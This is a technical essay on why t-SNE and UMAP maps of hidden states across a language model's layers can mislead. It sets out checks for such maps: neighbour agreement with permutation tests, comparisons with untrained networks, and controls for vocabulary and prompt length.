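A single extra point can erase the clusters on a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE showed as two clear clusters. They then added one point at the average of all the others, and the clusters disappeared. A PCA map of the same data hardly changed, apart from a new dot in the middle.

This happens because points in a high-dimensional cloud are farther from each other than from the centre. If each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, two points in the same cloud are about $\sqrt{4000} \approx 63$ apart, but each is only about $\sqrt{2000} \approx 45$ from the centre. The added point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point, by a wide margin. At a perplexity of 30, by a rough calculation, it receives about half of every point's probability, and the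 rest is spread over hundreds of others, leaving little to hold each cluster together. At a perplexity of 1, the team prove that one added point can make a dataset with a silhouette score of 0.42 indistinguishable from a completely unclustered one.

They ran a related test on data much closer to a transformer's hidden states, using 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, each represented by a vector of 1,024 numbers from the language model RoBERTa. They added 220 points (about 10%), each a blend of a cluster centre and ten randomly chosen articles, designed to link articles on different topics. This halved the map's silhouette score with respect to the topics. An ordinary set of prompts is unlikely to contain so many points that link different topics. Still, adding a batch of generic or ambiguous prompts might have a similar effect, blurring islands on the map even though the hidden states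 of the original prompts had not changed.

Distant outliers do much less damage, because t-SNE hides them. When the team added 1,100 of them to the BBC data, the topic clusters remained visible and the outliers blended in among them. The team measures how far out a point is by dividing the width of the empty gap between it and all the other points by the diameter of those points (or by 1, if the diameter is less than 1). They prove that, for large datasets, this ratio cannot exceed about 3.27 on a finished t-SNE map, however extreme the outlier was in the data. In their experiments it rarely exceeded 0.2.

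t-SNE can hide outliers because it measures similarity differently in the original space and on the map. In the original space, even an extreme outlier keeps a minimum total similarity to the other points. On the map, a dot far from all the others has almost none, and this mismatch pulls the dot back towards the others. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart, whereas t-SNE mixed them in with the rest. So if a network processes a few puzzles completely differently from the others, a t-SNE map is a poor way to find them.

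Sometimes t-SNE misses clusters even when no points have been added. *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) presents five real datasets, from sensor readings of the space shuttle to simulated particle collisions. In each case, the table of similarities has clear blocks, with most of the high similarities inside clusters. Yet the maps look like a diamond of many fragments, a ball or a "hairball". Changing the perplexity, tested from 10 to 150 on three of the datasets, did not help.

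Two improved optimisation algorithms did not reveal the main clusters either, although their maps usually had a lower loss and so were better by t-SNE's own measure. A different method, stochastic cluster embedding, did show the clusters, but its maps had a higher t-SNE loss on all three datasets.

These datasets range from 58,000 to 11 million points, far more than most layer-wise plots. A perplexity of 30 covers about 5% of 600 puzzles but only 0.05% of 58,000 shuttle readings, so the puzzles seem less likely to fragment into tiny groups. More relevant to small plots is Yang, Chen and Corander's test, on well-known datasets, of the conditions under which t-SNE is guaranteed to show clusters. Linderman and Steinerberger's condition failed for 23% of same-cluster pairs in a standard set of object photographs and for 48% in a set of handwritten digits. Arora, Hu and Kothari's separation condition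 failed on every dataset the team checked. A jumbled panel at layer 1 is evidence against very clean, round clusters, but real clusters are seldom that clean, and messier ones could be present without showing up.

### Which failures UMAP shares

UMAP has most of the same problems. When Bergam and colleagues ran it on the blood cells and the impostor dataset, both again showed clear clusters, although the clusters' positions changed. Small changes to 200 equidistant points again produced very different maps. UMAP also pulled in distant outliers and tended to put them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE usually leaves them at the edge. Adding a single point disrupted UMAP less than t-SNE, but adding several could still change the clusters' shapes considerably.

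Adding a constant to all the plain distances, rather than the squared ones, leaves UMAP's weights exactly the same. This is because UMAP subtracts each point's distance to its nearest neighbour before it computes any weights, as the formulas in Damrich and Hamprecht's *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) show. In the two-group example, adding 10 turns distances of 1 and 2 into 11 and 12, which lowers the silhouette score from 0.5 to 0.08 but doesn't change UMAP's weights.

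UMAP can also distort data that are already two-dimensional. Damrich and Hamprecht gave it 1,000 points from a flat ring, with the correct picture as the starting position, and it squeezed the ring almost to a thin line. They trace this to the same sampling shortcut that gives UMAP its compact clusters, and show that the map depends mostly on which points are neighbours and very little on the weights between them. When they inverted the weights for a set of worm cells, so that the closest neighbours had the smallest weights, the map looked about the same, if not slightly better.

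### The dispute over single-cell maps

These maps are most fiercely disputed in single-cell genomics, where biologists measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of many cells and then map the cells in two dimensions. The problem is much the same as with hidden states, except that biologists look for cell types instead of rules. Chari and Pachter (2023) argue in *The specious art of single-cell genomics* that the maps do more harm than good, even for exploration.

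They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest neighbours in the full gene data. The average Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common, was consistently above 0.7. For a single cell, a distance of 0.7 means that only about 14 of the 30 neighbours are the same. The map also distorted larger-scale relationships. When cell types were ranked by how close they were to one another, the ranking on the map had a correlation of at most 0.4 with the ranking in the full data. Some distortion is inevitable, because by their calculation, preserving all the distances between 10,000 cells to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions.

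In one example, they merged two sets of pancreas cells with two different methods and measured how well the sets mixed. In the full data, both methods mixed the cells to a similar extent. On the UMAP maps, one method appeared to mix them well and the other hardly at all, and t-SNE produced similar distortions. Someone who saw only the maps would have wrongly concluded that one method mixed the cells better, and comparing two panels of a layer-wise plot could lead to the same mistake.

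"The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics" describes a neural network trained to arrange cells in the outline of an elephant while roughly preserving distances between and within cell types. On the paper's two measures, the elephant preserved those distances as well as t-SNE and UMAP did, or better.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced this result but rejected the conclusion, because both measures concern distances, which t-SNE does not try to preserve. They instead measured how often a cell's neighbours on the map belong to the same cell type. The figure was over 90% for t-SNE and UMAP on all three datasets, and under 62% for PCA and the elephant. The cell-type labels came from earlier clustering, which could have biased the comparison, so they also simulated data with known types and got the same outcome.

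This convincingly answers the elephant argument, but much of the criticism still stands. Lause and colleagues deliberately address only that argument and not, for instance, how maps can misrepresent mixing. In their own results, the maps retained fewer than 40% of each cell's ten nearest neighbours on every dataset, which confirms that most individual neighbours are wrong. The wrong neighbours are usually cells of the same type, so a map can show groups reliably even when it gets individual neighbours wrong.

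The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Lause and colleagues agree with Chari and Pachter that the maps distort distances and that nobody should use them for quantitative analysis. They recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, which researchers should then test in the full data. Chari and Pachter had already argued that a map is a poor source of hypotheses if the user cannot tell which features are distortions, and that people will adjust the settings until they see what they expect.

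Useful discoveries made with t-SNE and similar maps support the case of their defenders. A review by de Bodt and colleagues, who include Kobak and one of UMAP's inventors, lists clusters of retracted papers, wrong labels and duplicated samples that researchers found using such maps. The reviewers also mapped 485,900 paragraphs from Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by 768 numbers from a language model. t-SNE and UMAP showed clusters for recognisable topics, such as video games and mathematics, while PCA showed no clear clusters. The maps could be useful in these cases even if their distances were wrong, because people could check the patterns they found.

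Researchers also disagree about whether the exaggeration is a fault. Lause and colleagues found that the cell types had a much higher silhouette score on the t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the original data. Bergam and colleagues would call that a misrepresentation, but Lause and colleagues suggest that the original distances are the problem, because they are full of unwanted high-dimensional noise.

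Lee and Verleysen (2011), in *Shift-invariant similarities circumvent distance concentration in stochastic neighbor embedding and variants*, had already presented additive invariance as a strength, because independent noise in many dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. In the two-group example, if noise in 768 dimensions adds 10 on average, the amount varies by only about 0.6 from pair to pair, much less than the gap of 3 between the groups. The silhouette score falls from 0.5 to about 0.11, but nearly all the closest neighbours still come from the right group, and t-SNE can show the groups as if the noise were not there. Lee and Verleysen argue that this invariance accounts for much of t-SNE's success. As evidence, they cite a related method that performs as well as t-SNE without a heavy-tailed curve.

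The filter has limits. If the noise added 100 on average, it would vary by about 5 between pairs. That is more than the gap, so many of the closest neighbours would come from the wrong group. Near-duplicates also interfere, as Lee and Verleysen note, because t-SNE can disregard only the part of the squared distance that all of a point's neighbours share. If two puzzles differ in a single name, the distance between them may be close to zero, which leaves almost nothing to disregard.

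Filtering out noise makes it easier to see whether puzzles with the same rule are neighbours at all, but it can also remove the evidence that abstraction grows with depth. The "noise" includes the details of individual puzzles, which might fade from layer to layer while the part of the hidden state that reflects the rule stays the same. The silhouette score in the original space would then rise steadily, but the row of maps might hardly change because t-SNE filters each layer separately.

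## Making a series of maps across layers and checking it

A researcher has to choose the inputs, the token to plot, the scaling and the settings before running t-SNE, and the colours afterwards. Some of these choices can create or remove a pattern of clusters growing from layer to layer, without any change to the network.

### Inputs and tokens

If every puzzle with the first rule is about trains and every puzzle with the second is about cakes, no t-SNE setting can show whether the network groups the puzzles by rule or by theme. Each rule therefore needs the same mix of themes, templates and lengths. It also needs the same mix of correct answers, because the network uses the last token's hidden state in the final layers to predict the next word. If most puzzles with one rule have the answer "yes", the cluster for that rule at layer 12 may just be a cluster of puzzles with that answer.

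Near-duplicates cause a different problem. If 600 puzzles come from thirty templates, each filled with twenty sets of names, most of a puzzle's close neighbours may be the 19 others from its own template. The map could then show thirty small clusters and reveal little about the three rules.

The choice of token alone can produce a jumble at layer 1. Many prompts end in the same word, such as "Answer:", so a researcher who plots the last token plots that word 600 times. Before the first block, its vector is identical for every puzzle, apart from any part that encodes its position. Information about the rest of the puzzle has to arrive through attention, and little of it may have arrived after one block. The average over all tokens contains the puzzle's vocabulary from the start, so its early maps can show clusters where the last token's maps show none. Plotting both takes little extra work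 and shows whether the early layers look jumbled only when the last token is plotted.

### Scaling and PCA

Hidden-state vectors vary a lot in length. ICLR Blogposts found that in the middle layers of the language models GPT-2 and LLaMA, the first token of a text has a far longer vector than any other. The other tokens' vectors lengthen gradually with depth, then sharply in the last block.

A very long first-token vector can ruin an average over tokens. If it is 50 times as long as the others, it outweighs the other 39 tokens of a 40-token puzzle combined. Even if all the puzzles start with the same word, the average divides that vector by the number of tokens, so the map may mostly show how many tokens each puzzle has. Leaving out the first token solves this, as does scaling every vector to length 1 before averaging, although scaling discards any information in the lengths.

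A few coordinates, known as rogue dimensions, can also have much larger values than the rest. Suppose that 767 of BERT's 768 coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and the last has one of 50. On average, the ordinary coordinates add about $2 \times 767 = 1{,}534$ to the squared distance between two hidden states, and the large one adds $2 \times 50^2 = 5{,}000$. The large coordinate accounts for 77% of the squared distance, so the map mostly reflects it.

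Scaling each vector to length 1 doesn't help here, because the same coordinate dominates within every vector. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation helps, but it also gives the same weight to coordinates that hardly vary as to the others. It seems sensible to make the maps with and without this division and distrust any pattern that appears in only one version.

Centring, which means subtracting the average hidden state, changes nothing if t-SNE uses Euclidean distance, because the average cancels out of every difference. It does change cosine distance, which compares directions. If one coordinate is about 100 in every hidden state and the other 767 vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, two unrelated states have a cosine similarity of about $10{,}000/10{,}767 = 0.93$. Centring removes this false similarity.

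Many researchers then use PCA to reduce the vectors to about 50 coordinates before running t-SNE. With 600 puzzles this saves almost no time, so the main benefit is less noise. But PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, and these may not include the difference between the rules. Fifty components might also keep 95% of the variance at one layer and 60% at another, and two panels could differ just because of this. The figure should therefore report the percentage for each layer, and the later checks should use the full vectors.

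### Perplexity, starting layout and seeds

The maps of all layers should use the same perplexity, and the researcher should repeat the series at several values, perhaps 10, 30 and 100 for 600 puzzles. De Bodt and colleagues recommend varying settings like perplexity, which show different aspects of the data, and leaving the optimiser's technical settings at their defaults. They also suggest reporting the range tried and whether the result held throughout.

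The first two principal components are usually a better starting layout than a random one. They give the large-scale arrangement of the map some basis in the data and make the figure reproducible. But they make different runs look more alike, so agreement between runs that share a starting layout is weak evidence. The test runs should start from random layouts with different seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices).

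A map can look the same on every run and still be wrong. For *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets. On one artificial dataset, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. On a single Gaussian cloud in three dimensions, the runs were almost identical, but they all showed dense and sparse patches that the cloud does not have. Checking several seeds would have made someone more likely to trust those patches.

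Nylund and colleagues therefore recommend changing the data slightly before each run, by adding a little noise or leaving some points out. In their tests, adding 1% or 5% noise reduced the false patterns without much effect on the average quality of the maps. For the puzzles, one could leave out a random tenth of them each time and check whether the three islands still appear.

The ICLR Blogposts study used UMAP to map the outputs of the attention and feedforward parts of GPT-2 and LLaMA, fitting each map to 100,000 vectors and then placing 500,000 others on it. The two kinds of output occupied separate regions in every run, so that finding does not depend on the seed. The GPT-2 maps were very stable overall, but three of the six LLaMA maps shown had stray points far from the rest, and in one of them these squashed nearly all the data into a small blob.

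The outliers were punctuation and formatting characters. One text had a single outlier among 90,068 vectors, a full stop. Another had 137, nearly all of them vertical bars. The full stop and the bars almost overlapped on the map, but the cosine similarity between the full stop and one of the bars was only about 0.08. A small, remote group of points on a map may therefore have nothing in common except being unlike the other points.

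### Comparing one layer with the next

t-SNE normally fits each panel of a layer-wise plot from scratch. Rotating or mirroring a map leaves its loss unchanged, so an island that is at the top left in layer 6 and the bottom right in layer 7 may not have moved in any meaningful sense. Sizes and gaps are no better, because t-SNE adapts its neighbourhood widths to each layer separately. People misread gaps even on single maps: Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers and found that researchers frequently use them to judge how clusters relate to one another.

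Procrustes alignment rotates, mirrors and rescales one map to match another as closely as possible. This makes a series of maps easier to read, since a cluster stays in roughly the same place if its neighbours do. It doesn't make the distances between clusters comparable across maps, because it transforms each map as a whole and leaves the relative distances within it unchanged.

AlignedUMAP fits the maps jointly, with a penalty for moving a point too far from one map to the next. *Emblaze* (Sivaraman, Wu and Perer, 2022), a tool for comparing sets of vectors, includes it. The penalty suppresses random movement, but it complicates claims about depth because it also pulls each layer's map towards those of its neighbours. An island at layer 6 may partly come from a real cluster at layer 7.

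Another option is to put all the layers into one map. The 600 puzzles and twelve layers then give 7,200 dots, but the differences between layers can hide the differences between rules. One experiment with GPT-2 pooled the hidden states of 400 short passages from all layers, well over 200,000 vectors. PCA showed an orderly drift from the first layer to the last once all the vectors had the same length. t-SNE gave a more cluttered picture with some of the same trend, and UMAP showed nothing useful. A linear classifier identified which layer a vector came from with 92% accuracy, so the layers do occupy different regions, even though t-SNE and UMAP showed this poorly.

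A single PCA fitted to all layers is the easiest joint map to interpret because it applies the same projection to every layer. If two rules move further apart along the map's two axes, they have also moved further apart along those directions in the original space. The vectors should first be scaled to length 1, as ICLR Blogposts did, because the longer vectors of the later layers otherwise hide all other variation. The rules may still differ in directions that the two axes leave out.

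The comparison most people want from a row of maps doesn't require a map at all. If $N_6(i)$ and $N_7(i)$ are the sets of the $k$ nearest neighbours of puzzle $i$ at layers 6 and 7, the neighbourhood overlap is

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_6(i) \cap N_7(i)|}{k}.$$

With $k = 30$ and 600 puzzles, two unrelated layers would share about $30/599$, or 5%, of their neighbours. An overlap of 90% between layers 6 and 7 would mean that little had changed, however different the two panels looked. Sivaraman and colleagues show this measure on the maps by drawing a line from each point's old position to its new one, with bolder lines for points whose neighbours in the original space have changed more. *LayerFlow* (2025), a similar tool for language models, links clusters in consecutive layers and shows the maps' uncertainty.

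### Choosing the picture after seeing it

Twelve layers, three perplexities, five seeds and four ways of colouring the dots give 720 pictures. A researcher who publishes the clearest one is selecting for clarity, which favours chance patterns as much as real ones. If each of 20 independent colourings had a 5% chance of looking convincing by accident, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did.

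This can happen without any dishonesty. The GPT-2 experimenters who got three different pictures continued with PCA alone, which had shown the result they were hoping for. Their classifier supported that result, so they may well have been right. De Bodt and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer eye-catching maps, and that separation between the classes contributes to this. One of the nine experts whom Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed described t-SNE as very useful if a model has "already learned what I wanted it to learn", and not that useful otherwise.

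For *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business to see how scientists use such maps. In exploratory work, scientists use the map to form a hypothesis, then test it with another method. In confirmatory work, they use the map itself as the test. For example, one team measured honey with an "electronic tongue" and took separate clusters on a PCA map as confirmation that the device could identify the flowers the honey came from. In a third pattern, researchers first check that the map separates some known groups, then colour it by other variables to look for something new.

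Researchers most often used maps to confirm a hypothesis, although maps are least suited to that purpose. Cashman and colleagues suggest that scientists who want to know whether their data distinguish two groups should train a classifier on all the dimensions instead. They also found that papers often didn't report settings such as perplexity. Most researchers probably used the defaults, but a reader can't rule out that some picked the value that best fitted their hypothesis.

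A chemistry paper in their sample shows how selection can look in print. It reported that PCA could not clearly separate three species related to turmeric, but did not show that plot. It then reported success with a second method, which, unlike PCA, uses the species labels to find its axes, so some separation was to be expected.

A layer-wise plot captioned "from memorising to reasoning" is being used as a confirmatory analysis, so the researcher should fix the layers, settings and colours before looking at the results. Alternatively, the researcher can explore freely with half of the puzzles and then apply the single chosen analysis to the other half, ideally with different templates. In either case, the supplement can show every layer and several seeds.

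The researcher should colour the dots by theme, template, length, correct answer and whether the model got the puzzle right, as well as by rule. This can show whether the islands match the templates better than the rules, which the researcher needs to know before writing the caption. Plotting the dots in random order stops the last colour from covering the others.

### Checks in the original space

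The second of the four claims, that the hidden states group by label in the original space, must be checked with measurements of the full vectors. A statistical test on the map's coordinates is not enough, because its result would also reflect the distortions t-SNE introduced.

One useful number is nearest-neighbour label agreement: the share of each puzzle's $k$ nearest neighbours that have the same label, averaged over all puzzles. Its chance level depends on the sizes of the groups. If group $g$ has $n_g$ of the $n$ puzzles, the expected agreement under random labels is

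$$\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n} \cdot \frac{n_g - 1}{n - 1}.$$

For three groups of 200 this gives $199/599 = 0.33$. For groups of 400, 100 and 100 it gives 0.50, so an agreement of 0.5 would be well above chance in the first case but no better than chance in the second.

Suppose nine hidden states are spaced evenly around a circle, labelled A, A, A, B, B, B, C, C, C in order, and $k = 2$. The middle state of each group has two neighbours with its own label, and the two at the ends have one each. Each group therefore scores 4 out of 6, and the overall agreement is $12/18 = 0.67$. The chance level is $2/8 = 0.25$.

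A label-permutation test shows how easily chance could produce this. It keeps the hidden states fixed, shuffles the labels many times and recomputes the agreement each time. This example is small enough to count every labelling instead. Of the 1,680 ways to assign the nine labels, only the 18 that keep each group in one unbroken block score as high as 0.67, so the p-value is $18/1680$, or about 0.011.

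With 600 puzzles, 999 random shuffles are enough for most purposes. If the researcher wants to report the best of twelve layers, each shuffle should apply the same shuffled labels to all twelve and record the highest agreement among them. Comparing the real maximum with these shuffled maxima corrects for picking the layer after seeing the results. If the puzzles come from thirty templates, and each template has only one rule, the test should shuffle the labels of whole templates. Otherwise it treats the twenty near-copies from each template as independent evidence.

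A small p-value shows only that the labels and the geometry are related. With 600 puzzles, an agreement of 0.36 could easily pass the test despite being barely above the chance level of 0.33. The test also doesn't show whether the relationship comes from the rule or from some surface feature correlated with it.

The silhouette score changes when a constant is added to every squared distance, as Bergam and colleagues do. Neighbour agreement, like t-SNE, does not, because it depends only on which points are nearest to each other. If agreement stays at 0.95 from layer 6 to layer 12 while the silhouette score rises from 0.02 to 0.40, puzzles with the same rule were already neighbours at layer 6, and the change is in how much the hidden states contain besides the rule.

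Neighbour preservation is also worth measuring, because it shows how faithful each map is. It is the share of a puzzle's $k$ nearest neighbours in the original space that are still among its $k$ nearest on the map. De Bodt and colleagues note that the absolute values of such measures are hard to interpret, but they can be compared with the chance level, which is 2.5% for $k = 15$ and 600 puzzles. A map that preserves 40% is therefore well above chance, though still far from perfect.

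*t-viSNE* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren, 2020) points out that a single average can hide a poorly preserved region, and it computes preservation locally so that users can see which parts of the map to trust. Researchers can also compare label agreement in the original space and on the map. If it is 0.6 in the original space and 0.9 on the map, t-SNE has made the clusters look purer than the neighbourhoods they came from.

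### Finding clusters without a map

The nine states on the circle have no gaps between groups, yet they score 0.67 for agreement and about 0.33 on the silhouette. Both measures show that states with the same label lie close together, but not that they form separate clusters. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) looked for separate clusters directly, without reducing the data to two dimensions.

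Their method estimates the density of hidden states around each point from the distance to its 16th-nearest neighbour. It then finds the density peaks and merges any two if random sampling could explain the depth of the dip between them. It uses the labels only at the end, when it compares them with the clusters by the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for a match no better than chance and 1 for a perfect match.

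The team applied this to 9,181 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, using the last token's hidden state at every layer. When the prompt included five worked examples, the index for subjects reached 0.82 near the start of the 32-layer Llama-3-8B. In 75 of the 77 clusters at layer 4, more than 80% of the questions came from a single subject. Without worked examples, the index stayed below 0.27. After about layer 16, the number of clusters dropped from 60–70 to 10–20.

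In the later layers, the clusters tended to correspond to the letter of the answer, A to D, especially after fine-tuning (further training on questions of this type). The index for letters reached about 0.25 in the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and 0.45 in the much larger Llama-3-70B.

Shared text could explain part of the early clustering, because the pool has only five worked examples per subject and prompts on the same subject apparently have most of their text in common. Density estimates also become unreliable when the data vary in more than about 15 to 20 directions, and a few of the layers reach that limit.

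A layer-wise plot would look very different depending on how its dots are coloured. The clusters would probably fade with depth if the dots were coloured by subject, and grow if they were coloured by answer letter. Growing clusters also aren't necessary for good answers. Doimo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B until it was about as accurate as the original model given five worked examples, but the original's index for letters stayed below 0.05 with those examples.

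## Checking against untrained networks and surface features

Clusters can pass every check in the original space and still have nothing to do with abstraction. The architecture may produce them, because attention can pull hidden states together even in an untrained network. Researchers test for this by comparing the trained network with an untrained copy. The groups may also differ in vocabulary, format or some other surface feature that the network preserves. Testing for that requires inputs in which the surface features and the rule vary separately.

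### How attention forms clusters without learning

Attention adds a weighted average of the tokens' vectors to each token's own vector. Three learned matrices normally control the weights and the information that gets passed on. In the simplest mathematical model, all three are the identity matrix, so they contain nothing learned, and every vector has length 1. A layer then updates token $i$ as follows:

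$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot x_j}}{\sum_k e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot x_k}}, \qquad x_i \leftarrow \frac{x_i + \sum_j w_{ij} x_j}{\left\| x_i + \sum_j w_{ij} x_j \right\|}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the weights favour similar tokens. If two tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and $\beta = 1$, each token's weight is 0.62 on itself and 0.38 on the other. Their similarity rises to 0.77 after one layer, 0.92 after two and 0.98 after three.

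*The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) proved that self-attention by itself can pull many tokens towards a few points, whose positions depend on the starting tokens. The model it studied is much simpler than a real transformer, with the same weights in every layer, a single attention head (real blocks run several in parallel), and no feedforward networks or normalisation.

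*A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) adds normalisation. In its simulations, tokens quickly form a few clusters, which then merge much more slowly. Random matrices give qualitatively the same picture as identity matrices. The paper also examines ALBERT, a trained relative of BERT that reuses one block's weights at every layer. For a paragraph from Wikipedia, more and more pairs of tokens had a similarity close to 1 as depth increased.

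*The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) states the theorem that, in the simplified model with unlimited layers and three or more dimensions, almost every starting arrangement of tokens converges to a single point. But the tokens can stay in several clusters for a long time first, and a network with 12 layers may stop during that phase.

Real untrained networks have different random weights in each layer, which changes the outcome. Fedorov, Sander and colleagues proved in *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (2026) that two tokens can then end up either at the same point or at opposite points. Their simulations also show opposite groups with more than two tokens. So the tokens in an untrained network need not collapse to one cluster, and could even form two well-separated ones.

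*Part 1*, from a 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong, tested the theory on real models by measuring the share of token pairs with a similarity above 0.9. In an untrained ALBERT, the share reached 100% by about layer 3 on every prompt. In the trained version, it stayed near zero for the 12 layers the model was designed for, and the tokens collapsed together only when the experimenters applied the block many more times. An untrained GPT-2 Large levelled off at about 75%, while the trained GPT-2 Large and XL stayed between roughly 1% and 16%. In these models, training mostly counteracts the clustering that the architecture produces.

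This doesn't hold everywhere, since the share reached 87–97% in the trained GPT-2 Small. A single large coordinate shared by all the hidden states can also produce similarities above 0.9, even without clusters.

These results are about tokens within one prompt, which attend to one another. They apply more directly to maps with one dot per token than to the imagined plot, where each dot is a separate puzzle. The network processes each puzzle on its own, so attention cannot pull two puzzles together directly. But if the starting tokens determine where the clusters form, two puzzles with nearly the same words should end up in nearly the same place. An untrained network could therefore produce islands of puzzles that share a template.

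### Comparing a trained network with an untrained copy

An example from Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, shows why comparing with an untrained network matters. It uses a small image classifier, not a transformer, that learned to tell cats from cars with 86.5% accuracy. Birchfield made t-SNE maps of the 16 numbers the network computes for each test image, before and after training. On the trained map, 78% of the dots had a nearest neighbour of the same class, compared with about 62% on the untrained map.

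With two equally common classes, chance is about 50%. The trained network is 28 percentage points above that, but 12 of those points were there before it had learned anything. The effect of training is the remaining 16 points, and a reader who saw only the trained map's two islands would overestimate it. The untrained map looks like a complete jumble, so the 12 points would be easy to miss by eye. (Birchfield measured agreement on the maps, for one trained and one untrained network. Repeating the measurement on all 16 numbers, with several random networks, would make it more reliable.)

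Untrained networks beat chance because random weights scramble the input but preserve some of the similarities in it. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports this for language models, using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other. If one group scores 5, 4 and 2 and the other 3, 1 and 0, the first group's member scores higher in 8 of the 9 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

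The researchers searched the raw coordinates of three language models for interpretable features. The trained models scored 0.80, 0.76 and 0.84, and the same models with random weights scored 0.61, 0.60 and 0.68. The researchers attribute the random models' scores above 0.5 to similarities between the input embeddings (the tokens' starting vectors), which random weights partly preserve.

Some measures hardly distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a hidden state down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, and the team scored how well the explanations identified where the features were active. In the larger models, features from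 trained and random transformers got similar scores.

But the features themselves differed. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, whereas in random models most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A change across layers that appears only after training comes closer to showing abstraction than a high score at one layer does.

Researchers can randomise a network in several ways, and Heap and colleagues compared three:

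1. The network's actual weights from before training, if the developers have released them.
2. New random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix.
3. The same as the second, but with the trained input embeddings left in place.

The second version is useful because training changes the size of the weights, which affects how much each block alters the hidden states. On several of the team's measures, this version resembled the trained model more than the original starting weights did. The third version separates the effect of the learned word vectors from that of the trained blocks. If it groups the puzzles as well as the trained network does, the word vectors may account for the grouping, with the trained blocks adding little.

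As a further check, the team fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding. This would leave little information about each puzzle except its length. If the hidden states still grouped by rule, the puzzles for different rules probably differed in length.

The comparison between the trained and untrained networks is fair only if both get the same puzzles and the researcher uses the same token and scaling for both. It should be based on label agreement in the original space rather than on the maps. It makes sense to use at least five untrained networks, because a single one may be unusual.

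Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, use an untrained copy, shuffled labels, shuffled layers and several projection methods as controls. Shuffling the layers adds little, because it destroys any steady trend with depth, even one that an untrained network would show. They also expect the untrained model to show no structure at all, but Birchfield's 62% suggests this is wrong.

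### Reasoning and recall prompts

Training can also produce clusters that reflect only surface differences. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (August 2026), Shaheen Nabi ran 400 prompts through Qwen3-0.6B, a 28-layer language model. Half were maths problems, which Nabi labels reasoning, and half were trivia questions, labelled factual recall. A PCA map of the last layer shows two clear clusters.

Nabi then scored each prompt along a single direction, the difference between the two groups' average hidden states. On prompts held out from that calculation, the scores separated the groups with an AUROC of about 0.99 at layer 1 and 1.00 from about layer 18. The groups were almost perfectly separable after a single block, before the network could have done much reasoning.

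The words alone explain nearly all of this. TF-IDF represents a text by how often each word occurs, giving less weight to words that are common across the texts. A classifier using only these weighted counts had an AUROC of 0.991, almost the same as with the hidden states at layer 1. Maths problems and trivia questions use different vocabulary, and one round of attention is enough to copy much of that difference into the last token.

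Prompt length is an even simpler feature, and it alone separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.994 in an early version with one maths dataset and one trivia dataset. Pairing prompts of nearly equal length left only 20 prompts, so Nabi added two more datasets and matched the groups by ranges of length. This reduced the AUROC for length to 0.66 but did not remove the difference in vocabulary.

The best hidden-state classifiers made about one error in 400 prompts, compared with 16 for the word counts. Nabi reasonably takes this as a sign that hidden states contain more than word statistics, but the extra information could still be superficial. It could include word order and sentence structure, which word counts ignore. A trained model also has word vectors in which "dollars" is close to "cents", so a classifier can handle words it never saw in its own training examples.

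Nabi suggests that early layers separate the groups by vocabulary and format, and draws no conclusions about what those layers compute. A t-SNE map of layer 1 might look jumbled despite the AUROC of 0.99, because the direction that separates the groups might account for little of the variation. If clusters then appeared in later layers, the maps would seem to show reasoning emerging, even though the groups were separable from the start.

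A question's format can be as misleading as its vocabulary. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) examines function vectors, which are sums of the outputs of the attention heads that most affect a model's answers. The vectors for open-ended questions in two languages clustered by concept, such as "antonym" or "category", but those for multiple-choice questions all clustered together regardless of concept.

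*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) looked at a narrower set of heads, those that matter in every format. In these heads, multiple-choice prompts did cluster by concept, but each concept's vectors were nearly perpendicular to its vectors in open-ended questions. A t-SNE plot of either format alone could have shown separate clusters for the concepts and suggested a shared abstraction that did not carry over to the other format.

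### Building inputs that separate surface from rule

Before running the network, the researcher can check whether the puzzles' vocabulary alone predicts their labels. A bag-of-words baseline represents each puzzle by its word counts and measures label agreement among its nearest neighbours, just as for hidden states. If agreement reaches 0.90, the puzzles need rewriting, because a t-SNE map can't show whether the network groups them by rule or by vocabulary.

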